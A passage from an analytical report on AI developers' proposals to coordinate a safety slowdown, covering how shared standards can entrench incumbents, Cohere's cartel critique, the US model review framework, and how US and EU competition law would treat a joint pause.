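Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as they differ in so many other ways. A shared reputation is clearly not enough, though. It brought both the nuclear and the chemical companies together, but only the nuclear companies built a system that could find and embarrass a careless member. Frontier developers also share a reputation, as the reaction to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed. That gives them a reason to cooperate, but they could use the cooperation to reassure the public, as the chemical companies did.

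King and Lenox stress the state's role in this difference. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish companies that INPO could only criticize. King later looked at a wider set of schemes. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he found that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful often use outside parties to check compliance. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that these checks do little without the threat of regulation.

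AI developers have only part of this. They have good reason to take the Super Intelligence Force's warnings seriously, but an official who wanted to close a nuclear plant could point to a licence and to decades of agreed engineering standards. The accord gives nobody comparable power over a training run, and experts still disagree about what would make one safe.

Measurement is even weaker. The law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it was a member of Responsible Care, and researchers needed those reports to discover that the program had not reduced pollution. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI. Outsiders hear about failures when a company discloses them or a victim notices, and a developer that looks harder for problems may appear worse than one that doesn't. Embedded evaluators could help if they can compare companies and if somebody outside the industry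 sees the results.

The developers also cannot do a company much harm by expelling it. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum could go on training models exactly as before. INPO could not close a plant either, but it could report problems to an insurer and a regulator that could penalize the utility. Biologists' reliance on grants gave their funders similar power. No insurer or funder has such power over all the frontier developers, some of which can pay for their own research.

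The developers also compete much more fiercely than the utilities did. The carmakers competed hard too, and they dealt with the cost of cleaner engines by agreeing that nobody would make theirs too clean. AI companies that meet to set common safety standards could do the same without any bad intentions. Each would be relieved to learn how little testing its rivals planned to do, and the common minimum would gradually become the most that anybody did. This would be less likely if every company were free to exceed the standard and the names of those that did were published.

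## How shared safety rules can protect incumbents

Companies that write a common standard can set it too low, as the carmakers did, but they can also set it so high that smaller rivals can't afford to meet it. The second error entrenches the existing leaders by making it harder for newcomers to challenge them. A rule can have this effect even if the people who wrote it care only about safety.

### What compliance costs a small company

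Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its rivals more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price. If its sales stay the same, it gains whenever the market price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a rule costs a leading AI company 10 cents per subscriber and its smaller rivals a dollar, and the price of a subscription rises by 40 cents. The leader makes an extra 30 cents on every subscriber. It doesn't have to lose money first, as a firm does when it sells at a loss to ruin its rivals, and it gains even if they survive.

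Many safety duties cost about the same whatever the size of the company. In another invented example, a duty to test and document models costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25% for one that takes in $200 million. If the small company used to make a profit of $30 million, it now loses $20 million a year and may close. If half its business then goes to the large company, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving the new customers, the large company gains $60 million. After paying $50 million for the duty, it has a net gain of $10 million. With ten such rivals, its net gain would be $550 million.

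European privacy law provides some evidence that shared rules can protect incumbents. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop the small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share, although many people had hoped the law would restrain them. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

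Fixed costs probably matter less at the frontier. A company that can raise billions of dollars for chips can find another $50 million for testing, and its investors will pay if they expect it to grow. The companies most at risk are a tier below, with customers but modest revenue. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* makes the related point that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

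### How a slowdown can freeze the ranking

A limit on how fast developers improve their models can protect the leader even if compliance costs nothing. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on a capability scale and improve by 10 points a year, while a follower's score 80 and improve by 20. Without a limit, the follower catches up in two years. If a rule limits everyone to 5 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points for as long as the rule lasts. Meanwhile, the leader can sign long contracts and collect data from its users.

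Other forms of restraint have the opposite effect. If the rule instead caps everyone at 110, the leader reaches the cap in one year and the follower draws level six months later. If the speed limit applies only to the company in front, the follower catches up in 16 months instead of 24. Whom a slowdown favours therefore depends on whether it limits the rate of improvement or the level reached, and on who has to obey it. Amodei has proposed a speed limit but has not fixed its terms.

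The reactions in September fit this theory only partly. According to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to catch up, wanted no part of a joint arrangement. But Musk, whose company was not the leader either, had endorsed Amodei's essay. Hoffman thinks technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel and limit competition among themselves, as the oil-exporting countries in OPEC do by limiting production to support prices. He may well be right, but a formal rule that bound all of them would not depend on their getting along.

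A pause on releases also leaves a loophole if the developer can keep using the new model itself, because its engineers could use it to build the next one while customers and rivals wait. The White House's review framework may partly close this loophole. Nolan reports that under it, the government would hold a submitted model in a secure environment and limit access by the developer's employees.

### Definitions, evaluators and early access

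Whoever defines a "frontier model" or a "safe" one decides which companies must bear the cost of compliance. Large companies have an advantage even when they act in good faith, because they know the most about the subject and officials naturally consult them. A definition based on their testing methods will suit their models. A rule that requires an approved evaluator will suit companies that already work with one, while a newcomer may have to wait for an appointment.

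Companies can also influence definitions by leaving them unspecified in their proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that OpenAI had worked out preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which the system would depend. Officials would have to fill these gaps later, probably with help from the few companies that understand the technology. Rivals could also try to influence those decisions, however, so the gaps are weak evidence that OpenAI left them deliberately.

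Insiders also have a less obvious advantage in access to information. A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum misses the warnings that members share, and may discover the same flaw only when somebody exploits it. Early access to models creates a similar divide. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns. A company that receives such a model before its competitors can use it to find and fix holes in its own software. There are good reasons to restrict a powerful hacking tool, but choosing who gets it first also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

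### Why a selfish motive settles little

Critics often call this regulatory capture. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller says capture occurs when a dominant company shapes regulation so much that the rules protect incumbents rather than the public or competition. He compares it to makers of patented drugs designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. He suspects Amodei of something similar, because Anthropic could afford independent testing and complicated paperwork while a ten-person start-up could not.

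George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation mainly benefits the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To show capture, a critic needs evidence that the industry deliberately moved the rules away from the public interest. Showing that a company benefits from a rule is not enough, because many good rules also benefit companies.

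*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how selfish and unselfish supporters of a rule can help each other. Baptists want the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the ban because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can take the bootleggers' side while quoting the Baptists. The two groups need not meet, and in an AI company the same person may have both motives.

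American rules on coal smoke are a good example of the harm such an alliance can do. Power stations could have cut their sulphur emissions cheaply by burning cleaner coal from the West. But from the late 1970s new plants had to remove a fixed percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned, so even plants burning clean coal needed expensive equipment called scrubbers. Environmentalists supported the rule, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers.

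Self-interest had a much better result with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. DuPont may have been just as self-interested as the coal companies, but the protocol addressed the harm directly.

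Knowing who gains from a rule can help people decide what to scrutinise, but they still have to examine the rule itself. Opponents of AI rules have motives too. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* describes an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The letter came from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run such models. Most of the large AI companies signed it, but Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not.

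### Cohere's case against a cartel

The fullest attack on the leading developers' plans came from a competitor, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere. On 13 September 2026, he published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a reply to Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", which had appeared the day before. Gomez accepts that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails. He points out that Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving.

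He objects that a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies would set safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances. The companies were asking governments to relax competition law so that they could do this, and he thinks they were using fear to get their way. He calls the arrangement "a cartel by any other name". He wants standards based on scientific evidence, with more people having a say in them. Two days later, he told a conference in Toronto that people should be alert whenever a chief executive asks for an exception to anti-cartel laws, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026).

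The first of Gomez's two precedents is credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed reliable ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, so it gave official status to three agencies. Gomez writes that it never published criteria for others who wanted that status. The agencies earned their income from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later, still only three agencies had official status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

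Lawrence White's *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch the status of "nationally recognized" rating agencies in 1975. The commission published no criteria for the status until Congress changed the law in 2006. An agency had to be nationally recognized to get the status, and it could hardly become recognized without it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

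But the SEC did admit four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, and mergers brought the number back to three. Agencies had also begun charging borrowers shortly before the SEC acted, so the SEC did not create that conflict of interest. More competition might not have helped, either. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the smallest of the three, grew, its rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Borrowers could shop around for a better rating. For AI, who chooses and pays the auditors may therefore matter more than how many are approved, and under the White House accord each developer hires its own.

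Gomez's second precedent is the exemption from competition law that the European Commission gave carmakers in 1985. He says carmakers lobbied for it by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who was qualified to sell and service them. In the regulation's preamble, the Commission makes the milder argument that cars need expert maintenance, which manufacturers and selected dealers should cooperate to provide.

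The exemption let a carmaker give each dealer a territory, discourage it from selling other brands and forbid it to supply unauthorized resellers. Customers had the right to buy in another country, but the same car could still cost far more in one member state than in another. In 1998 the Commission fined Volkswagen for going beyond the exemption by pressing Italian dealers to turn away German and Austrian buyers. In 2000 the Commission concluded that the system was not giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. New rules in 2002 gave independent garages better access to technical information and let authorized repairers work without also selling cars.

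This supports Gomez's suspicion of safety as a reason for control, but it is a poor example of a cartel. The exemption covered agreements between each carmaker and its own dealers, not among carmakers. The American carmakers' pact on pollution controls would have been a closer match for what he fears.

Cohere stands to gain from Gomez's criticism. It competes with the companies he criticizes and markets itself to governments and businesses that do not want to depend on them, so fear of American control helps its business. In June, after the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, told G7 leaders that they faced "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere had agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion.

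Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make him or Amodei wrong. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so it has not opposed every voluntary promise. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier might even help Cohere catch up. People who don't run a rival company have made similar accusations. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants want a "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), though he also called coordinating on safety "a very hard problem".

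### Who decides what Washington reviews

The federal government's voluntary review of new models is an existing rule against which to check Gomez's fear. According to several news reports, the leading companies are helping to shape the review, and some critics take this to mean that the companies are writing their own thresholds.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with companies, but companies have no formal part in that decision. Officials are to design the rest of the framework "with AI developers", including how companies submit models and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access.

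Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said the government was also talking to "many more" companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that various smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August, but Nolan's source said only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework itself. So the three leading companies had an early say in the procedure, but there is no public evidence that they chose the classified threshold.

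The formal division may matter less than it appears to, because the definition is so loose. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found no clear definition of either condition. A month later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cited one source who said the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". In practice, a leading developer has much freedom to decide whether its own model counts.

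That freedom helps the leading companies avoid scrutiny more than it helps them burden others. The order rules out a compulsory licence, and the framework excludes open models, which many challengers build. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Some people in the industry pushed for 14 days, and the final order allows 30. A company that wanted the review to keep rivals out would be unlikely to push for such a short one. The companies seem to have wanted a light rule for themselves, which is the carmakers' old error rather than the one Gomez describes.

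Excluding open models could still hurt their makers. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Even companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one. Secrecy makes this worse, since only companies in the process receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also left out some frontier developers and did not make the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

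### Barriers that might be worth having

Defenders of safety rules reply that a threshold can spare small companies. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under such a rule, neither Miller's ten-person start-up nor the company with $200 million in revenue in the invented example would have any duties.

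Exempting small companies is a good answer to the fixed-cost problem, but it creates two others. If a duty costing $50 million applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $490 million to $510 million would gain $20 million in revenue and spend $50 million on compliance. It might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a leader. Duties that rise gradually with size would avoid this. The second problem is that a small company can build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. Even an exempt start-up can also suffer if it relies on someone else's open model and a rule makes that model unavailable.

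Another reply is that delay costs the leaders the most money, because they have the most customers waiting for new models and officials watch them most closely. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market until the company had improved their security, and officials worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. But a leader's position also depends on what its rivals lose, so it may accept a delay that costs it a billion dollars if the same rule stops a challenger from taking ten billion dollars of its business.

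The strongest reply is that easy entry may itself be dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually meant a higher risk of disaster. The European Union's antitrust chief takes the opposite view, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition can help when customers can compare products and leave a careless supplier, but it helps much less with a catastrophe that no customer can foresee. If a company cannot afford to contain a model that might attack other people's computers, the public is better off if the company doesn't build it, even if that also suits OpenAI.

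Supporters of a safety rule that creates a barrier to entry should have to show that the rule reduces danger and doesn't just keep out competitors, though the barrier alone doesn't prove capture. Much depends on whether an equally safe newcomer can enter the market.

### Telling the two apart

Outsiders cannot know executives' motives, but they can check whether a rule accepts any method that achieves the required level of safety or only the method the leaders already use. The scrubber rule would have failed this check. If the leaders also gave away their testing tools, newcomers could comply more cheaply and the rule would be a weaker barrier to entry.

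The record of approvals would also help show whom a rule protects. A rule that protects the public should sometimes stop or delay products from the companies that wrote it. It should also let in newcomers that meet published criteria about as quickly as established companies. If the leading companies always pass while qualified newcomers wait for years, the rule is probably protecting the leaders, as the SEC's rule did.

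Prices are a less reliable guide, because an honest slowdown may raise them too. Higher prices with no reduction in dangerous behaviour would be more suspicious. A rule that stayed in force after researchers had found the danger to be small would be too, since the biologists' guidelines were loosened within a few years, once research had shown the danger was small.

If a company supports a speed limit on AI development while it leads but drops the idea once it falls behind, it was probably protecting its lead. Amodei was still asking for binding rules in November, months after the government had pulled his own company's models from the market. That is some evidence that he means it, but little evidence about whether the rules would be fair to Cohere.

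For now, outsiders can hardly apply these checks to the federal review, because the threshold is classified and the framework is private. The government has a good reason to hide its hacking tests from people who might learn from them. But it could still publish the definition of a covered model and the procedure for submitting one, so that new developers could find out whether the review applies to them without knowing someone involved.

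## How competition law treats an agreement to slow down

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely because agreements between rivals to do less often benefit the companies at their customers' expense. Courts therefore have good reason to examine such agreements closely, and they can demand internal documents that outsiders never see.

A cartel is a close-knit group with its own norms. Its members agree on a price or a quota, watch each other's sales, and punish a cheat by temporarily cutting their own prices. In Ellickson's terms, this may well be the best arrangement for the members, but the customers who pay more are outsiders. A court applying competition law mainly looks for the extra money that members collect through higher prices, which is R in the threshold model.

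### Two tests under the Sherman Act

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or per se. If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court normally condemns the agreement without asking why they made it. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts do this because such agreements are very likely to harm competition.

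Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a milder agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If the plaintiff can't show this, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

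A joint slowdown looks a lot like a limit on output. AI customers pay partly for the next model, so if the leading developers all delay it by six months, customers spend six months with an older product and can't get a better one elsewhere. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to a limit on output, instead of condemning it outright, if the arrangement is unfamiliar or if the industry cannot offer its product without some agreement among competitors. The court in the NCAA case applied it because sport requires such agreement, and the colleges still lost. AI companies can sell their models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to argue that judges know too little about AI pauses to condemn them outright.

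Customers who overpay because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a pact makes the service 5% less valuable to them. They would lose $240 million a year, and the companies would owe them $720 million for each year of the pact. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pact.

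### Engineers who thought price competition was dangerous

The best-known attempt to defend a restraint on competition on safety grounds came from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had about 69,000 members in the 1970s. Its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price before a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could compare engineers' experience and reputation but not their fees. If the client and the chosen engineer could not agree on a fee, the client had to start again with someone else.

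The Justice Department sued the Society in 1972. The Society replied that engineers who competed on price would make unrealistically low bids and then cut corners, which would endanger the public. The trial court ruled against the Society without deciding whether this was true, and in 1978 the Supreme Court agreed that it did not matter. The Court called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so a judge applying the rule of reason could not consider the argument that competition itself was harmful.

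Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if their makers cut corners, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. He left room for ethical rules that help competition work. A ban on deceptive bids might have been lawful, and by analogy AI companies could probably agree not to misreport their safety tests.

A badly designed bridge mostly endangers the people who cross it, who did not hire the engineer, so the Court knew that bystanders were at risk when it rejected the defence. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that judges might be more charitable towards AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. That seems optimistic, because the Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger, and in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021)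 it repeated that it does not give special treatment to restraints that serve other social goals.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out how it would work:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
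2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and does not publish the related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the companies stop. In voluntary pausing, only public pressure makes them stop. Felstead sees little legal risk here, because a Section 1 case needs an agreement and a company that stops on its own has not made one. Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were of this kind.

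In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with each other to hire a third party to run the tests, to tell each other about failures, and to stop when a model fails. Felstead thinks the legal risk is considerable. The companies would be promising each other to restrict research and supply, which a court could well treat as illegal per se.

A mutual auditor would replace that contract with several separate ones. Each developer would deal only with the auditor, who would test all the frontier models and tell everyone when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still halt another's work, and courts have treated separate contracts as part of one conspiracy. Apple signed its own contract with each of five book publishers in 2010, and a federal appeals court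 held in 2015 that it had organized a conspiracy to raise e-book prices.

The last version is a legal requirement to pause. It carries no antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, but it would be difficult to get through a legislature.

Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and penalize defectors. But these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

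AI developers' promises become riskier under competition law as they become more like norms, because a commitment to punish companies that break a promise both turns it into a norm and increases the legal risk. The safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024 carried little risk partly because no company committed to punishing another for breaking them.

Rivals may still watch and respond to each other without an agreement, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that companies that act alike without agreeing do not violate Section 1, so a slowdown reached this way would be lawful. But the firms would need to know a lot about each other's unreleased models, and they could not safely exchange that information in private. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings might supply some of it.

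One of OpenAI's oldest promises shows how easily a company's own decision to stop competing could become an agreement with a rival. Its charter says that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the rival would presumably have to consent to its help, which would create an agreement between them. He also doubts this will ever happen, because the charter does not define which rivals qualify or how close they must be.

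### Amodei asks for a waiver

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem when he called for pacing on 12 September 2026. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated between the companies. If it didn't, he suggested it could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman's remark that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption is compatible with this request if Altman meant testing and Amodei meant talks about speed.

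Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September. The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. But when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called this the first public sign of how the Trump administration saw the idea.

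Ferguson has a point about combining protection from newcomers with permission to coordinate. Newcomers can undercut companies that collude in a market that is easy to enter. If regulation keeps newcomers out but the companies inside still compete, customers get some of the benefit. Companies that are both protected and allowed to coordinate face neither newcomers nor competition from each other. But a sincere plan to slow AI might need both protection and coordination, because a slowdown among the leaders achieves little if a newcomer can overtake them without following the same rules.

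The administration's view did not soften. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors away. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. A waiver for conversations would let companies compare safety problems but might not let them agree on a release date.

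Some senators were more sympathetic. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress had not enacted an exemption by the time Amodei's essay appeared.

The White House accord of 29 September, which provides for regular meetings among the six companies, does not exempt them from competition law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up the price of petrol. The Supreme Court held that the scheme would have been illegal even if officials had "winked at" it. Meetings about testing should be safe enough, but if the companies used them to agree on how fast to train new models, Trump's signature would probably not protect them.

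### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial and an order for the companies to stop.

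Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses, and rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The Substack writer Amee Vanderpool adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement by employees of several AI companies.

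The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they meant to go ahead. If a judge accepts this, other companies will keep such questions to themselves, and outsiders would then hear less about what developers are discussing.

An agreement made in public can still be illegal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight names at the top and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors complied with the main demands, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had talked to each other.

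But those distributors had adopted a definite plan, whereas Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed only a general idea. The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show what subscribers had lost within six days. OpenAI's second pause began two days after they sued, but the company had an obvious safety reason of its own. The July statement is also weak evidence because it asked governments to act, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption.

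The lawsuit therefore looks weak on the public record, though Lehane's remark gives the plaintiffs a reason to ask what the companies discussed during those weeks. By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling on whether the case may proceed or whether the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers.

The plaintiffs are suing over the value of a subscription, the kind of loss antitrust law lets a customer recover. But they do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies controlled its safety.

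### Whether developers need an exemption

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful cooperation even if the companies would win in court. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. He expects most safety cooperation to be lawful, including joint tests, shared warnings and common research. The danger is that companies move from these activities into commercial matters, for instance by revealing release dates or agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price.

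Existing law protects some of this work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the ventures notify the authorities. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption for companies that exchange "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. This exemption would cover a warning, but it is less clear that it would cover an agreement to stop.

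The Justice Department and the FTC could also say in advance what cooperation they will tolerate. They published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. In November, antitrust experts were still calling for guidance.

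Restoring the old guidelines would do little to protect a pause. They offered a "safety zone" to groups with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects that left at least three independent competitors doing similar work. A pause is supposed to include nearly every frontier developer, so too few companies would remain outside it for the agreement to qualify.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance but no exemption from antitrust law, although a business lobby's panel might have been expected to be friendlier to the companies. One expert preferred direct regulation, arguing that the developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. Another mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

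*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is an example of that history. A private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings, which would have hurt the makers of steel pipes. The steel interests argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. They won the vote 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. An AI standards body with only a few members would be even easier to capture.

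Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to organize safety talks in the meantime. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is less hostile to the companies but also thinks existing law gives them more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Exemptions can also far outlast the reasons for them. Congress gave insurers a partial exemption in 1945 and did not remove it for health insurance until 2021.

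The two sides are partly talking about different things. Companies that want to share warnings or run joint tests probably don't need an exemption. They can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Chamber's experts are right that this process would be quicker and easier to correct than a statute.

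A binding pause would probably require Congress to act. A letter from the Justice Department would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, and no agency can overrule the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers. One expert on the Chamber's panel warned that this decision may forbid officials to weigh safety against competition at all. Congress could either exempt a pause from competition law or order one. Felstead considers an order the cleanest solution. An order would also suit outsiders better, because an exemption would let the companies decide whether and when to slow down. The case for an exemption is that Congress might pass one sooner, though even that is uncertain.

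### The European Union

European law could also apply to a pact among American companies if it affected competition in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development", and a joint slowdown fits that description rather well. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

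Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains a written exception. Companies may keep a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in the market. They have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and prove it if challenged.

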